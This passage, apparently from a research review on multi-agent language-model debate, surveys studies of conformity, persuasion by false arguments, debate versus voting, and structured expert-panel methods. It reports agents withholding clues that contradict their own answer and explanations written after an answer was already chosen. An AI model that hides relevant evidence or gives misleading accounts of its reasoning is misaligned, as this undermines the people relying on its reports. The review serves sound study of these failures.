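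Copying also can't correct an error unless a peer has the right answer. Of the 1,811 agents that were wrong and had kept their answer when alone, 891 had no peer with the right answer, and only 205 faced a majority that had it. Where a right answer was available, GPT-4o showed some ability to recognise it. After adjustment for how many peers backed the agent's own answer, 33.1% of the wrong agents moved to the right answer, while 24.4% of the right agents moved to a wrong one.

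A further test used the answer key to construct answers from four peers and showed them to 250 agents that had started out wrong. The agents' accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was right, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were. A single correct peer made little difference when the other three agreed on a wrong answer.

### What the reasons add

Debate is supposed to improve on this by letting agents examine one another's reasoning. But in Hao and colleagues' table, the agents that changed their answers only after reading reasons made slightly more new errors (166) than corrections (146). Individual accuracy across all the disputed questions rose from 42.2% in the reflection run to 45.9% with full reasoning, but the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with reflection, reading the reasoning turned 107 wrong majorities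 right and 107 right majorities wrong, and it used 57% more text.

Hao and colleagues also tested how agents respond to bad reasons. They gave an agent a correct starting answer and a peer that favoured one wrong answer, then varied what the peer wrote. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer only stated it, and 64.8% when the peer asserted that it was correct. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added paragraphs that could have accompanied any answer, along the lines of "this option fits the overall context of the question". It rose to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself.

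The 500 cases were chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to give way in them, so the adoption rates are weak evidence about ordinary debates. Length alone may also explain some of the longer messages' effect. Still, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus received the same material, and both were most often persuaded by the specific false argument, with adoption rates of 37.2% and 54.4%. The empty paragraphs did not increase adoption in every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate was 11.8% with them, compared with 23.8% for a bare assertion.

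In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the moment an agent changes its answer. They tested three small open-weight models, which researchers can download and inspect, and ran each debate among three copies of the same model. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and when to refuse a harmful request. They also ran a reflection control.

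For each multiple-choice answer that changed, Batra and colleagues went back to when the agent had read its messages but had not yet written any reasoning. They made it choose an answer at that point and checked whether it matched the answer the agent later gave.

| Model | Changes already settled, debate | Changes already settled, reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
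| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half or more of the changes during debate, the agent had in effect chosen its new answer before it began to explain it, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached that answer. Part of the gap between debate and reflection may arise because the new answer is usually already in the debate prompt, while an agent that reconsiders alone has to find one. The early choice could still change. When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning about a different question before Qwen's forced choice, the gap between debate and reflection fell from 43.0 points to 4.6, while neutral filler of the same length had almost no effect.

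An agent that chooses early has already read its peers' arguments, so they may still have influenced its choice. Batra and colleagues separated the peers' answers from their reasoning and measured how each affected the ratio of the model's probability for the peer's answer to its probability for its own. On Qwen, seeing only the answers multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and seeing only the reasoning by about 3.7. The reasoning also had a larger effect on Gemma. The researchers had removed the line that stated the final answer, but a model can often infer the conclusion from a worked argument, so the separation may not have been complete.

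Extra text can also lower an agent's accuracy without persuading it of anything. Bertalanič and Fortuna included a control in which agents read their peers' solutions to unrelated problems. On hard arithmetic, copies of Ministral 8B reached 48.3% accuracy when they reconsidered alone, 31.3% when they read the unrelated solutions, and 20.7% in a real debate. More than half of the drop therefore occurred even when the added text was irrelevant. In the debate, agents abandoned right answers 70.0% of the time and corrected wrong ones 10.7% of the time. They agreed with one another less after debate than after reconsidering alone, so they weren't simply conforming.

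Qwen2.5 7B behaved quite differently on the same task, abandoning 6.9% of its right answers and correcting 18.8% of its wrong ones. Even so, its debates were less accurate than either control, at 58.8% against 61.0% for reflection and 63.2% for unrelated solutions. So when agents revise their answers well during a debate, that doesn't show they needed the debate to do so.

### Whose words they are

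A normal debate prompt includes an agent's own previous reply and those of its peers, each with a label showing whose it is. Batra and colleagues swapped the labels without changing the replies. Labelling a reply as the agent's own moved the ratio of probabilities in that reply's favour by a factor of about 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the agent's own reply elsewhere in the prompt changed the ratio by at most about 3%, so the effect came from the label rather than the order.

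This preference for its own words makes an agent less likely to change its answer, but no more accurate. Agent A would give its own case for release more weight than an identical case written by C.

The same researchers described a peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the ratio in favour of the peer's answer by about 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Changing the peer from a member of the public to a professor multiplied it by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2, respectively. In all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description at all.

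This ordering is sensible, since a record on similar questions is better evidence than a title. But the records were invented, and the models could not check them. If the Friday program described Agent B as having an excellent record, B's estimate would probably gain influence whether or not the record existed.

Describing agents to their peers based on past behaviour may help. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, had six models discuss a user's claim over several rounds. They first measured how readily each model endorsed a user's false claim that contradicted its own earlier answer, and then told the agents how their peers ranked. The final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often when agents had the rankings. Accuracy tended to fall over the rounds without rankings and rise with them.

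However, the user was wrong on every question, so a warning about overly agreeable peers always favored the right answer. The same warning might do harm when the user is right. The experiment also tested deference to a user, which may differ from deference to another agent.

### Which agents give way

Influence may depend more on the agent that reads a message than on the one that wrote it. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) paired open-weight models from four developers on three tasks, each with two possible answers: recognising sarcasm, judging whether a statement was positive or negative, and answering yes-or-no common-sense questions. When two models disagreed, one read the other's answer and explanation and chose again.

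Each model answered every item ten times before reading another model's view and ten times after. If it called a remark literal in all ten runs before reading the opposing view and sarcastic in eight of ten runs after, the influence score was 0.8. Most scores were above 0.5. Average scores varied about twice as much between readers as between writers (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so a model that changed its answers after reading one peer's view tended to do the same with other peers. Smaller models were often as persuasive as larger ones from the same developer.

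Models that answered consistently at first were not less susceptible to peer influence. Gemma 27B gave about 98% of the sarcasm items the same label in all ten initial runs, yet its average influence score on that task was 0.89. GPT-OSS 20B changed its label between runs on 58% of the items, but its score was only 0.28. Gemma's consistency came partly from a bias toward one label, which it gave to 92% of the items although the two labels were about equally common. A model may repeat an answer because of such a bias rather than because it has a reason for it, and then it has little basis for keeping the answer when a peer disagrees.

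In Hao and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence was no better at predicting whether an agent would keep its answer. Average confidence at round 0 was 96.4% among agents that later changed their answers when reconsidering alone, 96.7% among those that later conformed, and 97.4% among those that never changed. Agent A's 90% confidence is therefore weak evidence of whether it will still advise release after reading C's objection.

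Laustsen and colleagues found that some models held more firmly to their answer after reading an objection. This happened in about 15% of cases on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment, and the effect was strongest with Qwen 72B. Agents can therefore err by holding too firmly to an answer as well as by giving it up.

The experiment did not include a run in which a model reconsidered its answer without a peer. When the peer agreed, the model almost never changed its answer, which suggests that being asked again was not the main cause of the changes. But the peer's agreement may itself have kept the model from changing its answer. The models were also fairly small and ran in compressed form.

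In one test, Laustsen and colleagues swapped the answers and explanations of Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 20B, so that each model received the other's text labeled as its own. Llama then became harder to influence and GPT-OSS easier. Both models gave more weight to the text GPT-OSS had written, whether it was labeled as their own or as the other model's. The content of a message can therefore affect whether a model changes its answer, in addition to the label effect that Batra and colleagues measured.

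### Copying, and an attempt to stop it

The clearest sign that agents have changed their answers without reasoning is that they swap them. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which Kristin and her son Justin visit Kristin's mother, Carol, and two agents must say how Carol is related to Justin. One answers "grandmother" and the other "mother". After reading each other's replies, each adopts the other's answer, so they still disagree, and the agent that was right is now wrong.

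Pitre and colleagues looked for such exchanges, and for agents that adopted a peer's wrong answer with an almost identical explanation. They studied debates between GPT-4o and its smaller version that were not settled by the opening answers, and found this behaviour in 21% to 42% of the possible interactions, depending on the task. In more than 20% of the debates that ended with a wrong answer, the right one had appeared during the discussion.

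These figures lack a reflection control, so some of the apparent copying may be instability. Similar wording is also weak evidence of copying on its own, because two agents that have understood the same argument may well describe it the same way.

One remedy tested was to detect when agents copied each other, swapped answers or deadlocked, and then have another model rewrite the question. With three GPT agents, accuracy rose from 60% to 74% on questions with several constraints but fell from 60% to 55% on trivia. Copying also declined. But the rewriting model had learned from examples with known answers, and it expanded the average prompt from about 30 words to about 100, so the gain may have come more from clearer questions than from more independent agents.

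That would fit the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues read, in which they traced about half of the wrong answers and deadlocks to agents that had misunderstood the question and another 40% to ambiguous instructions. If A takes "should we release?" to mean "will it work?" and C takes it to mean "is it worth the risk?", either may change its answer after seeing the other reading, even with no new information about the update.

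Hao and colleagues tried to discourage conformity directly. They built a statistical model to predict which agents would switch, using round-0 signs such as an agent's confidence and the number of peers that shared its answer. The model predicted switches to a peer's answer fairly well (AUROC 0.80), but it was much worse at predicting which agents would abandon a right answer for a wrong one (0.66).

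They then took the fifth of answers with the highest predicted chance of a switch and reran them, telling the agent to change its answer only if it could identify a concrete reason why the first was wrong and another was better. Among these answers, switches from right to wrong fell by 1.4 percentage points, switches from wrong to right by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (uncertainty range −3.5 to +2.0), so there was no detectable gain.

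When Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select agents that had started out right, the same instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group most at risk. But those agents could only lose by switching, and a company that uses debate won't have an answer key to select them. Without some way to check the answers, an instruction to stand firm also leads agents to keep wrong ones.

### When agents argue and nobody moves

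Qian had groups of two or three 2026 models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some groups were copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, others were three versions of GPT-5.6, and the rest combined GPT-5.6 Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. For each reply, the agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to test the other's position and not agree without a substantive reason, or no instruction about tone.

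Tone had a large effect on what the agents wrote. Depending on the group, they reported strong agreement with the message they were answering in 70.7% to 96.3% of friendly replies, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% of hostile ones. A separate model rated the replies without seeing the agents' ratings and mostly gave the same ones. Yet the agents changed their answer to the survey question in only 4% to 5% of the turns that Qian sampled. In each type of group, 92.2% to 96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones.

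Qian also told some agents to oppose their partner's central conclusion. The partners then reported far less agreement, but they changed their answer in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without forced opposition. Most of these changes came when an agent fully conceded. In groups of only GPT-5.6 models, every agent that strongly agreed with a peer's objection also switched its answer, although there were only 35 such cases. In one mixed pair, an agent switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question.

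Part of the contrast with Hao and colleagues arises because they reran only the disputed questions, about a fifth of the total, where at least one copy of the model had given a different answer. If agents had never changed their answers on the unanimous questions, full debate would have altered about 11% of all 24,500 initial answers and left 89% in place, which is not far below Qian's figures. This calculation probably understates the changes, since agents can also change unanimous answers when asked again.

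The type of question may explain why Qian's agents kept their answers even under forced opposition, which selection can't explain. An agent can discover that it got an exam question wrong, but a survey question about values may have no such error to find. The studies also used different models, and GPT-4o may be easier to sway than the models of 2026, although the wide gap between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus makes any general trend uncertain.

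Another likely cause is how much of their earlier output the agents could see. Qian's agents saw their initial answer and their earlier replies, including the reasons, while Hao and colleagues' agents saw only the option they had chosen. In the two open-weight models that Qian could inspect, the probability of the chosen option rose when the agent could see its earlier answer, from 45.9% to 93.0% in one model and from 77.7% to 98.7% in the other.

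Laustsen and colleagues tested this more directly by removing a model's earlier answer and explanation from its prompt. Llama 70B's influence on Qwen 72B rose from 0.13 to 0.76. When they kept the answers but removed both models' explanations, it was 0.53. When Llama was the reader, the first change had little effect and the second made it slightly harder to influence, so not every model needs to see its earlier answer and explanation to resist influence.

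No experiment has varied all these conditions one at a time, but the disputed exam questions seem the closer comparison for the Friday release. A company is most likely to consult several agents when the answer isn't obvious, and its three agents already disagree at round 0. Whether the update will run through the weekend without problems is also a factual question, so better information about the database could change an agent's answer. C has a good reason to switch to "release" if A reports that a rehearsal of the rollback succeeded. But if C switches because A and B repeat that the tests passed, its objection is still unanswered, even if nothing goes wrong that weekend.

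## How much does agreement after a debate prove?

Suppose Agent C gives way and the Friday debate ends with all three agents answering "release". C's vote may only repeat the other two, so the result may not represent three independent opinions in favour. The agreement is stronger evidence than the round 0 answers only if something in the debate made a right answer more likely. In the best-known mathematical model of debate, reading one another's answers doesn't make the agents more likely to be right.

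### Belief as a set of counts

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The probability that the agent gives a particular answer is that answer's share of the total count. The agent then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

In a simple example, three identical agents answer a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent starts with a count of 2 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 2/3. On average, the three agents give 3 × 2/3 = 2 right answers and 1 wrong one. When each agent adds these to its starting counts, it gets (4, 2), so its probability of answering correctly is 4/6, which is still 2/3.

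The same holds for any starting point. If an agent has belief p and a total count of T, and it reads N answers from agents with the same belief, its expected new belief is

(pT + pN) ÷ (T + N) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale. A single round can still go well or badly:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New counts | New belief in the right answer |
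|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8/27 | (5, 1) | 83.3% |
| 2 | 12/27 | (4, 2) | 66.7% |
| 1 | 6/27 | (3, 3) | 50.0% |
| 0 | 1/27 | (2, 4) | 33.3% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 66.7%. But the total count, which determines how firmly an agent holds its belief, has doubled from 3 to 6. One more wrong answer would lower the belief from 66.7% to 50% at (2, 1), but only to 57.1% at (4, 2). The agents have become more certain without any new evidence because they treated their own guesses as observations, and they will do so again in every further round.

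In this example, debate makes the majority vote slightly less accurate. A majority of the three independent first answers is right 74.1% of the time (20/27). After one round, all three agents hold the same new counts, and a majority of their next answers is right 72.4% of the time. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the chance outcome of the first round now affects all three, so a vote cancels fewer of their mistakes. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also notes that debate can change the correlation between agents without changing their expected correctness.

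### The assumptions behind the result

The proof assumes that the agents start with identical counts, each agent sees every answer, every answer has equal weight, and no agent checks the arguments.

If the agents start with different beliefs, individual beliefs move in a predictable direction. Let A and B start at (2, 1) and C at (1, 2), so that their average belief in the right answer is 55.6%. After one round, the expected belief of A and B falls from 66.7% to 61.1% and that of C rises from 33.3% to 44.4%, which leaves the expected average at 55.6%. Choi and colleagues show that the expected average stays level if all agents have the same total count and see all the answers. If the agents with more belief in the right answer have larger totals, they move less than the others, and the average rises.

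The proof can also fail if agents see only some of their peers' answers, but debate may still not improve their beliefs. Unequal weights are more promising. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that belief drifts towards the right answer if agents give more weight to confidence that tracks correctness.

The assumption that nobody checks anything matters most, since checking is the reason for holding a debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's own criticism to the model and finds that expected belief in the right answer rises if that criticism favours the truth. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the results of checking as extra counts and gives an exact condition for when checking helps. If an agent starts with four counts for the right answer and two for the wrong one, its belief in the right answer is 4/6,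 or about 67%. If checking adds two counts for the right answer, belief rises to 6/8, or 75%. If it adds one for each answer, belief falls to 5/8, or 62.5%. Checking helps only if the right answer's share of the extra counts is larger than its share of the existing ones. Checking that is no better than chance therefore does harm when the agents already lean towards the right answer.

The theorem describes agents that only count answers, so it doesn't prove that debate between real models is useless. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do more than that.

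### Voting against debating

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B on seven sets of questions, ranging from arithmetic to choosing the more helpful of two replies. They compared a majority vote over the first answers with nine forms of debate. With Qwen, the vote averaged 76.9%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama, the averages were 72.4%, 69.9%, and 62.0%. A vote without any exchange between agents therefore provides most of debate's advantage over a single agent.

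The averages overstate voting's advantage over debate. With Qwen, voting's lead came entirely from the two sets of mathematics questions. On arithmetic, voting was right 99% of the time, while the form of debate with the best overall average was right 76% of the time. On the other five sets, that form of debate was slightly ahead, 70.3% to 69.1%. With Llama, voting led on those five sets as well, 66.1% to 64.6%. In a smaller test with three GPT-4 agents on four tasks, voting scored within 1.6 points of three rounds of debate.

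Choi and colleagues also tracked the average accuracy of individual agents across rounds. It was mostly flat, as the model predicts, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds. The recorded rounds also seem to begin after agents first exchanged answers. On arithmetic questions, Qwen agents were right 81.4% of the time when answering alone, but 54.0% of the time in the first recorded round. Apparently, either reading other answers made the agents less accurate, or the longer prompts caused more replies to break off before the final answer.

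Another test used the answer key to freeze each right answer as soon as an agent gave it. Five rounds of debate then averaged 82.9% with Qwen, well above a plain vote. Agents had evidently been finding right answers and then changing them. Without an answer key, the closest substitute was to freeze answers that matched the majority, which raised two-round debate to 76.3%, still just below a plain vote.

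### Agreement on the same mistake

A majority answer can be right or wrong, whether the vote is two to one or unanimous. Batra and colleagues measured wrong unanimity, where all agents agree on a wrong answer. Their three models have roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much larger models that companies mostly use.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
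| Accuracy, debate minus initial vote (points) | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Wrong unanimity, debate minus reflection (points) | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |
| Effective independent voters after 12 rounds of debate | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Effective independent voters after 12 rounds of reflection | 2.10 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

In three-round runs, debate raised Qwen's majority accuracy from 88.0% to 89.2%. But all three Qwen agents agreed on a wrong answer in 9.8% of debates, compared with 6.6% when they reconsidered alone. With Llama, the agents all agreed on a wrong answer 19.2% of the time after debate and 11.8% after reconsidering alone.

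These results are compatible because a group's answer can be wrong with or without a dissenter. Debate slightly reduced the number of wrong majorities, but it made many of the remaining ones unanimous. A company that checks answers more closely when models disagree would therefore miss more errors after a debate. When the initial majority was wrong, debating groups of Qwen and Llama ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% under reflection.

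The initial majority seems to have decided many of these outcomes. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. For Qwen, the figure was 76% whether the final answer was right or wrong. The Friday debate also begins two to one, so a unanimous "release" is roughly what we would expect even if C's objection were sound.

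### How many voters are left?

The number of effective independent voters expresses this loss of independence as a single figure. If each agent's result (right or wrong) has variance σ², the average of three independent results has variance σ²/3. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. That is the variance one would get from

3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

independent agents. At ρ = 0, the formula gives 3. At ρ = 0.5, it gives 1.5, and at ρ = 0.95, it gives 3/2.9, or about 1.03.

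*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) uses the formula n ÷ (1 + ρ(n − 1)) to calculate how many independent agents n agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand agents would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

Agreement between agents is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. If three agents are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%. If they are always right or wrong together, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time.

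Batra and colleagues ran the twelve-round debates on a smaller set of questions, and the table's effective-voter figures cover only those on which the agents first disagreed. The debating groups had 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.90 to 0.97. The reflecting groups had 1.70 to 2.10, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.21 to 0.38. Agents that never communicate are also correlated, because copies of one model find the same questions hard. The effect of communication is therefore the difference between the debating and reflecting groups, rather than the debating groups' shortfall from three effective voters.

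Even so, the agents seem to have converged more than counting alone would explain. In the example that starts from (2, 1), one round reduces three voters to 2.57, and further rounds would never reduce them below about 2.15.

Across all questions in the twelve-round runs, Qwen agents agreed 99.3% of the time after debate and 83.6% after reflection. On the questions that had a reference answer, they agreed on a wrong answer 13.7% of the time after debate and 8.8% after reflection. If those questions produced agreement as often as the rest, about 14% of the unanimous answers were wrong after debate and about 11% after reflection, which would make agreement after debate slightly weaker evidence of a correct answer.

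### Two comparisons that a claim for debate needs

A debate may beat a single answer because it uses more computation, takes several samples, lets agents reconsider, or lets them read one another's answers. Separating these explanations takes at least two comparisons, one with a vote that uses the same amount of computation and one with a control in which agents reconsider their own answers without reading the others'.

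| Comparison | What stays the same | What a lead for debate would show |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | The model and the question | Some part of the extra work helped |
| Vote over the round 0 answers | The opening answers | The later rounds added something |
| Equal-cost vote | The amount of computation | Debate was a better use of it than more independent answers |
| Reflection control | The opening answers and number of rounds | Reading peers helped beyond reconsidering alone |

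The Llama results of Batra and colleagues show why one comparison isn't enough. Debate was clearly more accurate than reflection, but mainly because Llama's accuracy fell when its agents reconsidered alone. Debate's gain over the initial vote was inconclusive. The vote also took much less computation than the debate, although Batra and colleagues describe the two as equal. It used three answers, while round 0 and three rounds of debate produce twelve. A vote among twelve independent answers might have matched the one-point gains that the other two models made with debate.

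*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting using the same number of answers. For each of 23 open-weight models, it compared a debate in which three agents answered three times each with a vote over nine independent answers. Across four tasks, a single agent averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The vote was clearly better only on common-sense questions, by 2.3 points. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in total, because its agents had to read one another's replies.

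Nguyen and colleagues counted both reading and writing against the same limited token budget. Across 980 combinations of budget and group size, a vote over independent answers matched or beat debate in 93%, and debate did significantly better in only 0.5%. The gap almost disappeared when the budget was large. When it was small, the agents used so many tokens on reading that they had too few left for their own reasoning.

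Zhao and colleagues report that four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% after debate, compared with 71.6% for a vote over 20 independent answers. With OLMo-3-7B, the figures were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of debate's lead with Qwen came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without that set, the lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.8. Zhao and colleagues conclude that debate is not generally better than voting.

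Leads this small can also come from scoring errors. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same kind of test with an older rule for finding the final answer in each reply, debate beat the vote on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. Under their own rule, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Ferreira and colleagues found an error that made debate look worse instead. Long debate transcripts had overflowed the models' input limit without any warning, and correcting this moved debate from 1.8 points behind the vote to level with it.

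### When an exchange does add evidence

The counting model applies when agents share only their answers. If one agent has information that another lacks, the exchange can add evidence to the group's decision.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of two agents checking whether a delivery matches an order. One knows which type of connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which type the company delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50%. They can find out whether the types match by sharing the two facts, but not by sharing their estimates. In a larger version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, compared with all 60 when the facts were passed to a final model.

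The Friday release could have the same structure. Suppose A knows that the update requires version 14 of the database software, and C knows that the company's servers run version 13. Averaging their estimates won't reveal the conflict, but a one-line exchange will. If they then agree to wait, their agreement would be stronger evidence than any number of votes cast without those facts.

Back-and-forth helps most when an agent doesn't know which of its facts the other one needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of service decisions and another an error code to look up, and allowed only 64 tokens of messages. When the second agent sent its code first, Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the first agent had to choose what to send without knowing the code, they answered 74 correctly. A more compact way of writing the table removed this advantage on the tables tested, so the benefit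 came from getting the right fact across rather than from arguing.

Agents don't always share what they know, however. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, split clues among agents so that the group could find the right answer only by pooling them. They model the outcome with three rates. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its dissent with probability c, and after doing so it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability a. Agents that see dissent also correct themselves at a net rate γ. A small correct minority can grow only if c is below

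γ ÷ (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, for example, the threshold is 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, a wrong majority stays in place.

In tests with nine models, discussion generally helped less the further a group was above its threshold. Forcing every outvoted agent to repeat the majority's answer removed nearly all of the gain. Groups also recovered from wrong majorities more often than the theoretical model predicted, and they did so when agents shared hidden clues. Each message could contain only a recommendation and at most one clue, so persuasive writing cannot explain the gains. The gains were large on one outside benchmark and small on two others. Models that reason at length before answering tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold clues that pointed to other answers.

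Tools such as web search should help for the same reason as private clues, but Collaborative Calibration changed too many things at once to show what its agents' searches contributed. Using different models is a weaker substitute. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, teams of three different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of one model. But the mixed teams scored 1.0 point lower than a vote over independent answers from the same three models.

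Agents with identical information can also add something if they can tell good reasoning from bad. To test this, Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong arguments of equal length from earlier debates, removed every mention of the answer, and showed them to an agent. The ratio of the agent's probability for the right answer to its probability for a wrong one was about 7 to 240 times as high after a right argument as after a wrong argument, depending on the model and the questions. The agents were responding to the content of the reasoning, which the counting model rules out. This ability is far from reliable, though, since plausible false arguments can still persuade agents, as Hao and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

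Zhao and colleagues also recorded how often at least one agent had the right answer. In one set of debates on 300 exam questions, between slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, the initial majority was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds, both figures were 76.3%. Accuracy rose by four points, though some of that gain may have come from reconsidering, since there was no reflection control. On every question the group still got wrong, no agent gave the right answer, even if one of them had done so at round 0. Similarly, if C is right about the database but gives way, the final votes won't show its objection, and the company will find it only if it has kept the round 0 answers.

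## Which ways of organising the argument expose errors?

At round 0, one agent often has the right answer or objection, and the group then loses it. Agent C's objection about the database is useful only if the other agents examine it before C drops it. People who run panels of human experts worked on this problem long before language models existed.

### How human panels protect a minority view

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, without meeting. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, the experts revise their own, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public or lose face by changing their mind.

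Delphi is partly a defence against group polarisation, the tendency of discussion to push a group's average opinion further in the direction its members already leaned. Social psychologists have documented this since the 1960s. One explanation is that when most members lean one way, most of the arguments the group hears support that side. Another is that people like to hold their group's favoured view a little more strongly than the average member does.

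A shift towards the extreme is sometimes correct. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each then finds independent evidence that puts the chance of a trouble-free release at 70%. Each piece of evidence favours a trouble-free release by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 343 to 27, or about 93%. If all three base their estimates on the same test report, the right figure is still 70%, however long they talk. Copies of one model that have read the same documents are much closer to the second case.

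The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the experts argue. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Each expert looks into the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then see one another's estimates, question the reasoning behind them and sort out different readings of the question. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser combines these arithmetically, so the group never has to agree.

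For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then say how sure they are that the truth lies within the range. Earlier research found that this format reduces overconfidence. To judge calibration, the organisers count how often the ranges contain the truth. An expert could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the organisers also score how narrow the ranges are.

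Hemming and colleagues tried the protocol on 14 future events at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish on one reef and the number of days with water above 28°C. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, which worked remotely. The groups' pooled estimates almost always did better than those of individuals. Discussion improved both the individual and the pooled estimates, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. Clearing up wording could also help language models, since Pitre and colleagues traced about half of the failed debates they read to misunderstood questions.

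Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, report that the protocol also performed well in forecasting geopolitical events. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* found that discussion made such forecasts only modestly less independent, and that the groups' better accuracy made up for the loss. Language models may retain less independence. The debating copies that Batra and colleagues studied ended up equivalent to barely more than one independent voter.

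In the Friday case, the company could show all three agents the round 0 estimates and reasons, let them question one another, and then collect a second estimate from each privately. If C still put the chance of a trouble-free weekend at 60%, that estimate would count for a third of the average whether or not C had convinced anyone. But keeping the estimates private doesn't correct a lopsided discussion. C will have read two cases for release and only its own case against, and its second estimate may rise for that reason alone.

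### Whether to debate at all

Debate can make a right answer wrong as well as correct a wrong one, and it takes several times as much computation as a single reply. In *iMAD*, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) measured both effects with Gemini 2.0 Flash and then tried to predict which questions were worth debating. Three of their six question sets contained only text.

| | Medical exams | MMLU | School mathematics |
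|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, right | 76.6% | 86.8% | 71.3% |
| Wrong answers that debate fixes | 11.9% | 6.9% | 19.1% |
| Right answers that debate spoils | 6.6% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Debate on every question, right | 81.9% | 89.5% | 76.4% |
| Selective debate, right | 82.0% | 89.2% | 84.8% |
| Share of questions debated selectively | 13.5% | 7.5% | 21.9% |
| Tokens per question: one agent / always debate / selective | 653 / 4,034 / 1,300 | 764 / 3,348 / 1,010 | 618 / 3,446 / 1,025 |

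The system first has one agent answer, argue for a plausible alternative, and state its confidence in each. A small classifier then computes a score from 41 features of the question and the reply, including hedging words, contrasts and readability, as well as the stated confidence. If the classifier's score falls below a threshold, the system starts a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two sets of questions that were separate from the test material.

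The training labels recorded only whether the agent's first answer was right, not whether debate could correct a wrong one. Even so, on the medical questions the classifier sent to debate 60% of the errors that debate would fix and only 9% of the errors that debate would leave wrong. This fits the idea that a model is less certain about mistakes that debate can correct. On MMLU, whose questions are often short and factual, the classifier sent slightly under half of the fixable errors to debate.

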